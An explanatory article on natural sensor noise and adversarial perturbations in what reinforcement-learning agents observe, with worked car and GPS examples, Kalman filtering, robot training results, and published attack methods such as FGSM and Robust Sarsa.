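# Natural measurement noise and adversarial noise in what a reinforcement learning agent observes

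## The agent, its observations and what counts as a poor action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. The agent bases its choices on observations, such as camera images, joint angles or a position from a satellite receiver. An observation can differ from the actual state of the world because a sensor erred (natural measurement noise) or because someone altered the reading to make the agent do badly (adversarial noise). Either way, the agent may choose an action that suits a situation it is not in.

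Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS and may hit a wall because its reported position is wrong. Suppose the car is driving alongside the wall and can reach its goal by turning right just past the wall's end. If it turns a few metres early, it crashes. It can also drive on to the next junction, which is safe but slower.

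### States, rewards and value

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′|s,a) of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s,a,s′) for that step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on what may count as a state. A moving car's position alone would not count, because where the car goes next also depends on its speed and heading.

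A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is a high return, the discounted sum of the rewards to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Discounting keeps this sum finite when a task has no end, and favours reaching the goal sooner. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17.

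The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. In the car example, suppose the reward is 10 for a successful turn, 6 for arriving by the next junction and −100 for a crash. These numbers are invented, and the episode ends after any of the three outcomes, so discounting plays no part. Turning then has a value of 10 past the end of the wall and −100 alongside it, while driving on has a value of 6 in both places. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and another one, which here is 4 past the wall and 106 alongside it.

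In tasks with many steps, values obey a recursion known as the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The right-hand side adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, then averages this sum over the actions the policy may choose and the states that may follow.

### What the agent receives

The agent described so far receives the state itself, but real agents receive an observation o, which may be noisy, partial or both. In Murphy's example, an image of a door could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different action. Sutton and Barto count a robot's sensing hardware as part of the environment, since the agent cannot change it at will. On this view, sensor error occurs before the policy receives its input.

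The policy therefore chooses an action based on o, while the next state and the reward depend on the true state s and that action. A wrong reading affects the world only through the action it leads to. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) states that "only the policy is deceived by the perturbation". If a car is 3 metres short of the wall's end and its GPS places it 1 metre past, the policy turns the wheel as if the car had cleared the wall, even though the wall is still in the way.

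One notation covers both kinds of error. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*, use a noise mechanism N. Written N(o|s), it is the probability that the agent receives o when the true state is s, and it adds one sum to the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σₒ N(o|s) Σₐ π(a|o) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

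The policy now takes o as its argument. Transitions and rewards still take s.

With natural error, N depends on the sensor and its surroundings. It can vary with the car's location but does not depend on the car's policy. According to *GPS Accuracy*, a US government page, phones are typically accurate to within 4.9 metres under open sky and less accurate near buildings, so an error of 4 metres beside a wall is not unusual. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for agents under disturbance, models such error by adding a random number to the true state. By default, it draws the number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution or a uniform one between two limits.

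With adversarial noise, N puts all its probability on the permitted observation that leads to the lowest value. Zhang and colleagues call the set of permitted observations the perturbation set, B(s), and write the adversary as a function ν, so the agent acts according to π(a|ν(s)). The adversary's choice depends on π, so changing the policy may change the most harmful observation, but it does not change the receiver's error distribution.

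Sun and colleagues also point out that noise and policy combine into a single effective policy, π′(a|s) = Σₒ N(o|s) π(a|o), which describes how the agent appears to behave to someone who knows the true state. Suppose the car turns whenever its reading lies past the end of the wall, and its true position is 3 metres short of the end. If GPS error carries the reading past the end 2% of the time, the effective policy at that spot is to turn with probability 0.02, and the value is 0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 6 = 3.88. An adversary who can shift the reading by 4 metres makes the car turn every time, which lowers the value to −100.

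### The size of an error

Without a limit on B(s), the problem becomes trivial, because the adversary could show the agent anything and the observation would carry no information. The limit is usually a maximum distance from the true reading. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) defines B(s) as a ball of radius ε around that reading, where ε is the perturbation budget.

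The changes an adversary can make within a given budget depend on how distance is measured. Most work on attacked observations uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the straight-line distance. A GPS error of 3 metres east and 4 metres north has an ℓ∞ norm of 4 metres and a Euclidean length of 5. With a budget of 5 metres, the adversary can place the reported position anywhere in a circle around the car under the ℓ2 norm, or anywhere in a square with corners about 7 metres away under the ℓ∞ norm. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists both norms in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, along with the ℓ0 measure, which counts how many values changed, regardless of the size of each change.

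The difference between the two norms grows with the number of readings, because changing each of n values by ε produces a Euclidean length of ε√n. Zhang and colleagues attack a simulated humanoid robot whose state consists of 376 numbers, each of which they can change by up to 0.075. Changing all of them by the full amount gives a Euclidean length of about 1.45.

Budgets from different experiments are comparable only if the experiments use the same norm and scaling. Zhang and colleagues normalise the robots' sensor values before applying the budget, so 0.075 is not in metres or degrees. Their budgets range from 0.05 to 1.5 across the simulated robots. For Atari video games, with pixel brightness scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they allow 1/255, which is one brightness level in an ordinary digital image.

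Random noise may have no budget, since a Gaussian error has a typical size but no maximum. It can therefore do more harm than adversarial noise that has a budget. An adversary limited to 2 metres cannot push the car's reading past the end of the wall, so the car drives on and earns 6. Under GPS errors, which occasionally exceed 3 metres, it earns an average of 3.88. Anyone comparing random and adversarial noise "of the same size" has to state whether size means a maximum or an average.

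### Two meanings of "suboptimal"

Papers on noisy observations commonly say that the noise leads agents to take suboptimal actions, usually meaning actions worse than the best one for the true state. By that standard, turning 3 metres too early is suboptimal by 106. Suboptimal can also mean worse than the best action given the information available to the agent, and the two standards often give different results.

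Let p be the probability, given everything the car has received, that it is past the end of the wall. Turning is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) on average and driving on is worth 6, so turning is better only if p is above roughly 0.964. If p is 0.99, the car should turn, for an expected 8.9. It will crash in one such case out of a hundred, but turning will not have been a mistake. If p is 0.90, turning has an expected value of −1, so the car should drive on, and turning is a mistake even if the car gets through. A driver who knew the true position would still have turned nine times out of ten and earned 4 more each time.

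*Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) makes the same distinction between rationality and omniscience. In its example, a pedestrian crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is crushed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. Crossing was rational, and a pedestrian who could detect the falling door would have fared better without being more rational. An engineer can use this distinction to decide what to fix. If the car already makes the best use of its readings, retraining its policy will not help, but a better receiver might.

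An agent can still be at fault for acting on too little information. Russell and Norvig add that crossing a busy road without looking is irrational, because looking is one of the available actions. Similarly, a car that could slow down and take several more readings before the turn may be at fault for not doing so, even if turning is the best response to the single reading it has.

Whether an action counts as poor also depends on what information the agent is allowed to use. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) defines a filter f that restricts the information available to a policy, and calls a policy f-optimal if no other policy under the same restriction does better. A car that uses only its latest GPS reading could be optimal under that restriction and still do worse than a car that remembers the last ten readings.

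Mixing up the two standards causes practical problems when an agent learns by copying an expert who knows more than it does. In a small example from *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024), the expert takes a different action in each of two states, but the learner's observation makes the two states equally likely. If the learner copies the expert in proportion to its belief, it mixes the two actions, while the best policy given that observation always takes the same one. *IGDrivSim* (2024), a benchmark for autonomous driving, reports an experiment in which the learner had to search for the goal. The expert could see everything and went straight there, so its demonstrations contained no searching, and the learner got a poor return. When expert and learner had the same view, whether full or partial, the learner quickly reached the maximum return.

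The belief p depends on each reading having a fixed probability in each true state. Natural measurement error can meet this condition, and the resulting model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The condition fails when an adversary adapts to the policy, so Zhang and colleagues proposed a separate model, the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP).

### Neighbouring problems, and the question of malice

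Gu and colleagues sort disturbances by whether they enter through the observed state, the observed reward, the action or the environment. A faulty log that records an arrival the car never made corrupts the reward. A worn steering column that turns the wheels less than the policy demanded corrupts the action. Ice on the road changes the environment's physics, p(s′|s,a). An agent could observe the state perfectly and still suffer from all three. "Robust reinforcement learning" often refers to robustness to changed physics, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing this with robustness to wrong observations.

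Some observation errors are hard to distinguish from changes in the true state. If another driver blocks the lane, the true state has changed, and the car's camera records the change correctly. NIST describes an attack in which researchers stuck black and white stickers on road signs so that a classifier misclassified them. The stickers also changed the physical scene, but this counts as an observation error because the speed limit and everything else that determines the reward stayed the same.

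Whether an error is malicious depends on how it came about. The same GPS reading, 4 metres off, may come from a signal that bounced off a wall or from a transmitter that someone set up to mislead the car. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a speed-limit sign altered to show a different limit, a change the agent may have no means of detecting. The "adversary" in these papers need not be a person. Zhang and colleagues say it can stand for the worst-case noise in a measurement, and *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* allows it to be sensor noise or a mistake by the perception software.

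A deliberate error is not always adversarial. During the 1990s the US government intentionally degraded civilian GPS accuracy worldwide, a practice called Selective Availability that ended in May 2000. The degradation did not depend on how any particular receiver's owner planned a route, so for a car of that period it would have been natural measurement error with a wider spread.

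## Natural measurement error: sources, statistics and filtering

After Selective Availability ended, GPS readings still contained errors with physical causes. According to the University at Albany's *GNSS Error Sources*, inexact data about satellite orbits contribute less than 1 metre of position error, and the receiver's electronics contribute 1 to 2 metres. The atmosphere adds more by changing the speed of the signal. The US National Academies also list thermal noise in the receiver, which causes small random errors, and signals that bounce off buildings or water before reaching the receiver.

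If the car takes a second reading one second later, the thermal error will have changed, but the orbit error will be almost the same. A second receiver on the same roof will also share the orbit error. Averaging removes only independent errors, meaning that knowing one of them does not help to predict the next.

### The main kinds of error

In the table, s(t) is the true value at time t, o(t) is the observation, and e(t) and w(t) are random numbers with a mean of zero. In the last two rows, s and o are the true and observed brightness of a pixel, and k and r are constants of the camera.

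| Error | Common cause | Formula | Independent over time? | Independent across sensors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Heat in the electronics | o(t) = s(t) + e(t) | Yes | Yes |
| Constant bias | Poor calibration, crooked mounting | o(t) = s(t) + b | No | Only if each sensor's bias has its own cause |
| Drift | Temperature, vibration | o(t) = s(t) + b(t), where b(t) = b(t−1) + w(t) | No | Not if the sensors warm up together |
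| Quantisation | Rounding to steps of size Δ | o(t) = Δ × round(s(t)/Δ) | Only if the value changes by more than a step between readings | Not if the sensors round the same value in the same way |
| Delay | Transmission and processing time d | o(t) = s(t−d) | No | Not if the sensors share a processor |
| Dropped or frozen reading | Loose cable, failed measurement | o(t) = 0, or o(t) = o(t−1) | Rarely, as failures tend to come in runs | Not if the sensors share a cable |
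| Outlier | Reflected signal, mistaken detection | o(t) = s(t) + e(t), where e(t) is occasionally huge | Not while the cause persists | Not if the sensors share the cause |
| Low-light noise | Too few photons | o = s + e, where e has variance ks + r² | Yes | Yes, from pixel to pixel |
| Motion blur | Camera moves during the exposure | o = average of s along the path of the movement | Not while the movement lasts | No, as it affects neighbouring pixels together |

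Bias and drift are easy to see in inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Kok, Hol and Schön (2017), in *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation*, left a phone still on a table and calculated its movement from these sensors alone. Within 10 seconds, the calculated orientation had drifted by a few degrees and the position by several metres. Position is calculated by integrating acceleration twice, so a constant acceleration bias b produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. A bias of 0.05 m/s² produces an error of 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 10 metres after 20.

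Measuring the bias once and subtracting it helps only for a while. In a 55-minute recording, Kok and colleagues found that the rotation sensor's bias fell from 0.32 to 0.30 degrees per second on one axis and changed sign on another. *Learning IMU Bias with Diffusion Model* (2025) attributes such errors to temperature, impacts, vibration and other causes, and adds that the bias changes when the sensor is restarted. Common models of an inertial sensor, such as the one in *Customizable Stochastic High Fidelity Model of the Sensors and Camera* (2021), therefore add three terms from the table: a constant bias, a drifting bias and random noise.

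Independent noise can turn into drift when readings are added up. Suppose a robot calculates its position by odometry, adding up one speed reading per second, each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.1 m/s. After 100 seconds, the position error has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1 metre, and the error will be nearly the same a second later.

Some random noise can reduce the effect of quantisation. If a sensor rounds to whole metres, a car parked at 2.3 metres gets a reading of 2 every time, and averaging the readings doesn't help. With random noise of about a metre before the rounding, the readings vary and their average comes close to 2.3.

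A delay causes a position error of roughly the speed multiplied by the delay. The racing drone Swift, described in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023), uses an image network that takes 40 milliseconds to process a picture. At 22 m/s, the drone covers 0.9 metres in that time. The error always places the drone behind its true position, so averaging does not remove it, but a program can correct for it if the delay and speed are known.

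Dropped readings often occur where the agent most needs them. A stereo depth camera finds distances by matching two views of a scene, which tends to fail at edges. *DAWN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) models this for a walking robot's camera. The probability of losing a pixel is zero where the depth changes gradually, then rises with the square of the steepness, up to 60% at a sharp edge. The robot therefore loses readings along the edges of stairs and gaps.

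Outliers can distort a median much less than an average. If a reflection throws one of nine GPS readings off by 30 metres, the average moves by 3.3 metres and the median hardly moves. For this reason, *Perceptive Mixed-Integer Footstep Control for Underactuated Bipedal Walking on Rough Terrain* (2025) takes the median of 16 neighbouring height values to find the height of the ground under the foot of Cassie, a two-legged robot.

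Camera images can have several of these faults at once. In low light, random error grows relative to the signal. The photon count varies by about 1% at a pixel that collects 10,000 photons, but by about 10% at one that collects 100. Motion blur removes detail, and averaging equally blurred frames does not restore it. On Swift, blur made the software lose track of visual features, which led to severe drift in the odometry. Electrical interference can black out whole lines of an image. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues, 2026) reports that this fault cut one robot-control model's success rate from 90% to 2% in simulations.

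### What averaging removes

Suppose a parked car takes nine GPS readings with independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of σ = 3 metres. The average of n such readings has a standard deviation of σ/√n, which here is 3/√9 = 1 metre. If the receiver also has a constant bias of 2 metres, the average has the same bias. With 900 readings, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.1 metres, but the bias is still 2 metres.

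The car beside the wall should turn only if the probability that it is past the end is above roughly 0.964. With unbiased readings and no other information, this requires a single reading of at least 5.4 metres past the end, or an average of nine readings of at least 1.8 metres past it. But suppose the readings have a forward bias of 2 metres that the car's designers do not know about. Averaging does not remove this bias, so if the average is 1.8 metres past the end, the car will turn even though it is most likely 0.2 metres short of the end, and turning will cause a crash more often than not.

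Many errors are partly shared between readings. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

With ρ = 0.5, nine readings give a standard deviation of 2.2 metres instead of 1, and taking more readings cannot bring it below 2.1.

When a sensor's bias drifts, averaging more readings can make the estimate worse. Suppose each GPS reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and a bias that starts at zero takes a random step of about 0.1 metres between readings. The variance of the average is then about 3²/n + 0.1²n/3. It is smallest at around 52 readings, where the standard deviation is 0.6 metres, and grows after that. In measurements that Kok and colleagues show for two gyroscopes, averaging reduced the error at the expected rate for the first 10 to 20 seconds, after which changes in the bias began to offset the improvement.

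Plain averaging also requires the car to stand still. At 10 m/s, with one reading per second, the car travels 80 metres between the first reading and the ninth. To use old readings while moving, it has to shift each one forward by the distance it has driven since that reading.

### Filtering: predict, compare, correct

A filter does this by keeping a running estimate of the true state and a measure of its uncertainty. The Kalman filter is the most widely used. Suppose its last estimate put a car 3 metres along a road, with a variance of 1, and the car is driving at about 5 m/s.

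1. **Predict.** One second later, the predicted position is 3 + 5 = 8 metres. The speed is not exactly known, so the filter adds some variance, here 3, which makes 4.
2. **Compare.** A GPS reading of 10 metres arrives, with a variance of 1. It differs from the prediction by 2 metres.
3. **Correct.** The filter moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading. The fraction, called the gain, is the prediction's variance divided by the sum of the two variances: K = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The new estimate is 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 9.6 metres, and its variance is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8.

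The new variance is lower than that of either the prediction or the reading. The next prediction is 14.6 metres, with a variance of 3.8. As the cycle repeats, the gain settles at about 0.79, so each reading counts about a fifth as much as the one after it.

The correction step can also combine two sensors. In an example from Kok and colleagues, one sensor places an object at 0 with a variance of 0.25, and another places it at 2 with a variance of 1. Treating the first reading as the prediction gives a gain of 0.2, an estimate of 0.4 and a variance of 0.2. A simple average would have put the object at 1 because it weights both readings equally, even though the first sensor is more accurate.

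The estimate and its variance describe a belief, the probability of each possible true state given everything received so far. The general rule for updating a belief is

new belief in s ∝ p(o|s) × Σₛ′ p(s|s′) × old belief in s′,

where the sum is the prediction and p(o|s) is the correction. (For simplicity, this leaves out the agent's own action, which also affects the prediction.) The Kalman filter computes this belief exactly if the movement and the measurement are linear and all the errors are Gaussian. For other systems, engineers often use an extended Kalman filter, which approximates the equations by straight lines around the current estimate.

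### When the assumed noise is wrong

The filter also assumes that the errors have a mean of zero, are independent from one step to the next, and have known variances. If the GPS reading's true variance in the example above is 9 but the filter assumes it is 1, the filter still uses a gain of 0.8 and calculates a variance of 0.8 for its estimate. The estimate's actual variance is 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 9 = 5.9, which is higher than the prediction's variance of 4. With the correct GPS variance, the gain would have been 0.31 and the estimate's variance 2.8.

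Assuming too much noise does less damage here. If the true noise variance is 1 and the filter assumes 9, the actual variance of the estimate is 2.0. The estimate is still more accurate than the prediction, but its variance would have been 0.8 if the filter had assumed the correct noise variance.

A constant bias breaks the filter's assumption that measurement errors have zero mean. If every GPS reading is 2 metres too far forward, the filter's estimate also settles 2 metres too far forward, even though its calculated standard deviation is 0.9 metres. The filter cannot detect the bias from these readings alone.

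A second source of information can reveal drift. Swift's odometry drifts, but its camera also sees racing gates whose positions are on a map. Kaufmann and colleagues used a Kalman filter to estimate the drift and its rate of change, then subtracted both from the odometry. Azhari, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing*, also used a Kalman filter to correct drift with gate positions. Walking robots can use the ground in a similar way. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that shifts its terrain map up or down to match new camera readings, but reports that this is not enough when the drift is large.

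Wrong assumptions about measurement error have caused real crashes. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone that beat three human world champions in a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Sharp manoeuvres and vibration pushed the drone's accelerometer to its limit of 16 g, where its readings became extremely inaccurate. The Kalman filter's estimate quickly went wrong, and the drone crashed several times. The team then changed the filter to compare each accelerometer reading with a model of the drone's dynamics and use the model's value when the two differed too much. While the filter was using the model's values, they also increased its variance for position and orientation, which gave more weight to the camera. One of their controllers completed two of four flights without this fix and three of three with it. Seven flights are too few to establish a success rate,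 but the team also ran the new filter on recordings of the crashes, and its estimates followed the drone's actual path into the gate.

A filter can also discard readings that are too far from its prediction. In the Kalman example, a reading of 40 metres would be 32 metres from the prediction, when the expected difference is about √(4 + 1) = 2.2 metres. Without this check, the estimate would jump to 33.6 metres. Bahnam and colleagues used such a check, along with others, when electrical interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the camera images in ten flights. The drone finished both laps with half its images corrupted. With 75% corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed one gate and hit the next. If the filter's variance is too small, the check will discard correct readings too. Engineers also use this comparison to detect faulty sensors.

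### Sensor noise in the training of real robots

Most walking and racing robots that use reinforcement learning train in simulation, where observations are exact unless programmers add errors, often as independent noise at every step. For four-legged robots, *Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing* (2026) reports that this noise commonly ranges up to 0.1 m/s for speed and 0.2 radians per second for rotation. Such noise largely averages out over a few steps, so training with it does not expose a policy to persistent errors.

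In *From Festival Video to the Stage*, Shehata (2026) first used independent noise to train a policy for a humanoid robot that performs a Japanese festival dance. On the real robot, the position estimate drifted, and the policy made the robot step sideways to correct an error that did not exist. The robot finished the routine only on a foam mat with a person steadying it. Shehata then added drift to the simulated position estimate and trained the policy further. After this training, the robot danced for 22 seconds on a hard floor without support, its first sustained run.

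In simulation, the new policy's reward fell from 40.3 to 35.4 and its position error rose to more than half a metre, because it had learned to give less weight to the position estimate. A team that chose policies by simulated reward would have rejected it. The comparison on the real robot is only rough, because the floor and the sessions were not matched. Later policies started from this one, trained without the drift noise on gentler versions of the dance, and completed the whole routine. The final one danced for 9.7 minutes and ended about 1.5 metres behind where it had started. Shehata attributes this displacement partly to the policy following the drifting estimate again.

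Swift's designers measured the errors by flying the drone around the track for about 50 seconds and comparing its odometry with the positions recorded by an accurate external camera system. They then fitted a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the errors in position, speed and orientation. This model can generate new errors that change gradually over time, as real drift does, and the designers used these to continue training the policy.

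In simulated races with realistic observation errors, Swift completed the track, but three other controllers, including one trained with randomised observations and dynamics, could not finish a lap. All three did better when given the measured error model, but none completed the track reliably. In real races, Swift won 15 of 25 against three human champions. The error model was specific to the drone, its sensors and the track, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if the surroundings look different from those in training.

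The Abu Dhabi drone won without this kind of training. Its control network is designed for a perfect estimate of the state, so the team worked to make the estimate accurate. For example, the camera's flexible mount shifted after crashes, and a tilt of 2 degrees moves the apparent position of a gate 10 metres away by 35 centimetres. The team corrected for the tilt by comparing where gates appeared in recorded images with where they should have appeared. Their simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates less well, because it did not accurately model errors in the camera-based position estimate.

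Recent work on depth cameras simulates the sensor's faults in detail. In *Now You See That*, Sun, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to walk over stairs, gaps and platforms with most of the errors in the table above. These included holes from failed stereo matching, noise that grows with distance, scale errors of up to 10%, a camera mounted up to 5 centimetres out of place, and a delay of two to four frames. They tested the policies in simulation, on depth images that a neural network had altered to resemble real ones. A policy trained with the full set of errors succeeded in 98.9% of attempts, compared with 43.0% for one trained with only Gaussian noise and a few missing pixels. Leaving out the stereo holes lowered success to 90.4%, the largest drop from leaving out any single error. On the real robot, the policy trained with the full set succeeded in 88 of 90 trials, but the team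 did not report real trials of the simpler version.

Choi and colleagues compared three policies on a real robot, a small four-legged Unitree Go1. The first was trained on clean depth images, the second on noisy images, and the third on noisy images while also learning to reconstruct the clean ones. Indoors, all three did about equally well. Outdoors, where sunlight interferes with the camera's infrared light, they climbed 18-centimetre stairs in 60%, 70% and 80% of trials respectively, and crossed 70-centimetre gaps in 30%, 40% and 60%. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so a single trial changes it by 10 percentage points. The ranking was the same in simulation with far more trials, where average success on stairs, gaps and steps was 91.4%, 94.5% and 96.9%.

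## How adversarial noise is computed

An adversary needs information about the policy to choose a harmful error. The car in the earlier example turns whenever its reported position is past the end of the wall. An adversary who knows this rule and can shift the reading by 4 metres will shift it forwards when the car is just short of the end, so that the car turns into the wall. Without knowing the rule, the adversary might shift the reading backwards, and the car would drive on safely.

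A neural network contains no such written rule, so the adversary has to work out which changes matter from the network's internals or the agent's behaviour. With the simplest methods, the adversary tries only to change the agent's current action, while with the most thorough ones it plans over the whole episode.

### Changing the current action

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, took a method for attacking image classifiers, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and used it on trained agents playing Atari games. It needs the current observation x, the network and a budget ε. It assumes that the network's most probable action, a*, is a good one, and looks for a change that makes a* less probable. The quantity to increase is the loss J = −log π(a*|x), which rises as the probability of a* falls. The gradient of J gives the effect on J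 of a small change to each pixel. FGSM moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises J:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. Suppose a network scores "up" 0.2 higher than "down" for a picture of 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, and each pixel affects this difference by 0.01 per unit of brightness. Changing every pixel by 1/255 in the direction that favors "down" reduces the difference by 7,056 × 0.01/255 ≈ 0.28, so the network now chooses "down".

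Some networks, such as a deep Q-network (DQN), need an extra step. A DQN estimates the value of each action and chooses the one with the highest value. A very small change to the picture usually doesn't change that choice, so the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the values into probabilities when computing the attack, though the agent still chose actions by highest value.

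The norm used to limit the attack affects how the altered image looks. Under the ℓ∞ norm, FGSM spreads faint noise over the whole image. Huang and colleagues also tried the ℓ1 norm, which limits the sum of all the changes, so the adversary can make large changes to a few pixels. Their agents received four frames at a time, or 28,224 pixel values. With ε = 0.001 per value, the changes can total about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In Pong, an ℓ1 attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

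FGSM treats the network as linear around the current picture, an approximation that becomes less accurate further from that picture. A common remedy is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and keeps the result within the budget. More steps do not always do more harm. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a DQN agent playing Space Invaders, which averaged 509 points when not attacked. One gradient step reduced its score to 80, but ten steps reduced it only to 172. These averages come from only five games each. A possible reason for the result is that both versions aim to move the agent away from its preferred action, and the action it takes instead may be nearly as good.

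### Choosing a damaging action

To find a harmful action, an adversary can use a critic, a second network that estimates values and that many algorithms train alongside the policy. The critic attack looks for the observation ŝ that minimises

Q(s, π(ŝ)),

the value, in the true state s, of the action the policy takes when it receives ŝ. The attack changes the observation in small steps, using the gradients of both networks. Zhang and colleagues corrected an earlier version that had calculated the gradient as if the altered state were the true one.

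Some training algorithms, including the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learn only the value of states, V(s). Researchers have attacked PPO agents by looking for the observation with the lowest V(ŝ), but that observation is not always the most harmful. Suppose the car is 3 metres short of the wall's end and the adversary can shift its reading by 4 metres. A position alongside the wall has a value of 6 and a position past it has a value of 10, so an adversary that minimises V(ŝ) reports that the car is alongside the wall, and the car drives on and earns 6. Reporting that the car is past the wall would make it turn and crash, even though that reading has the higher value.

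In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a simulated two-legged walker, the attack on V(ŝ) reduced a PPO agent's return only from 4,620 to 4,589. Even a critic that estimates action values can point the adversary in the wrong direction if it is poorly trained or its estimates vary erratically with small changes in input.

They therefore proposed an attack called Robust Sarsa, which trains its own critic by observing the finished policy. For each recorded step, with state s, action a, reward r, next state s′ and next action a′, it adjusts the critic so that Q(s,a) is close to r + γQ(s′,a′). It also penalises the critic if a slight change in the action causes a large change in the estimated value. This attack reduced the walker's return to 914. On a one-legged hopper with a normal return of 3,168, it reduced the return to 2,757 without the penalty and 779 with it. But on the humanoid, the attack was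 more damaging without the penalty, reducing the return to 716, compared with 1,036 with it.

Their maximal action difference attack needs no critic. It looks for the observation that changes the policy's action probabilities the most. For a robot whose actions are numbers, such as motor torques, with Gaussian variation around a mean μ(s), it maximises

(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ)),

where Σ is the covariance of the actions. The expression is the squared change in the action, with more weight on motors that normally vary little. At the true observation the gradient is zero, so the search adds random noise to its steps to get moving. The weakness of this attack is that a large change in action may be harmless. If the car steers sharply away from the wall, its action changes more than if it drifts slightly into it. On the hopper, this attack left a return of 1,505, about twice what Robust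 Sarsa left.

### Planning over the whole episode

A critic trained on normal behaviour estimates the return the agent would get if all later readings were correct, so it can miss an attack that first leads the agent into a vulnerable position.

Suppose the car takes one reading per second. If the reading puts the car more than 9 metres short of the wall's end, the car drives 7 metres in the next second; otherwise it drives 5. It turns as soon as a reading puts it past the end, and it can still make the turn up to 5 metres past the end. The car is now 8 metres short of the end, and the adversary can shift each reading by up to 2 metres.

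Without interference, the car drives to 3 metres short of the end, then to 2 metres past it. There it turns and earns 10. If it drove 7 metres first, it would reach 1 metre short, then 4 metres past, and also earn 10. The critic therefore gives both speeds the same value, so an adversary relying on it has no reason to alter the first reading. At 3 metres short, a shift of 2 metres cannot make the car turn. At 2 metres past, the adversary can report that the car is level with the end, so that it misses the turn and earns 6.

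An adversary that plans ahead first reports that the car is 10 metres short of the end. The car drives 7 metres and is now 1 metre short. The adversary then reports that the car is 1 metre past the end, so the car turns into the wall and receives a reward of −100.

Finding such a plan is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, provided the agent's policy stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues proved this by treating the adversary as an agent in a new MDP:

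- The state is the true state s.
- The adversary's action is to choose an observation ŝ from B(s).
- The probability of the next state is Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s,a), which combines the policy's response with the environment's.
- The adversary's reward is the agent's reward with its sign reversed.

From the adversary's point of view, a fixed policy is simply part of the environment. The lowest value to which an adversary can reduce the policy satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum in it:

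V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

In a small problem, a computer can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. For the car, one can work backwards from the end. The value is −100 at 1 metre short, and 6 at both 3 metres short and 2 metres past. At 8 metres short, the adversary can choose between 3 metres short and 1 metre short, so the value there is also −100.

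A worst-case adversary therefore exists under the same mild conditions as an optimal policy in an ordinary MDP, and it can be deterministic. The result also requires the agent's policy to depend only on the current observation. If the agent has a memory, the adversary's state must include the contents of that memory, and if the agent keeps learning, the adversary's environment keeps changing.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* solves this problem for an agent on a small grid with a target and several traps. The adversary can report the agent's position as any cell next to the true one. The agent's policy is optimal when its readings are correct, but the adversary makes the agent run into a trap repeatedly. The policy is a table of exact solutions, so the attack does not depend on a flaw in a neural network.

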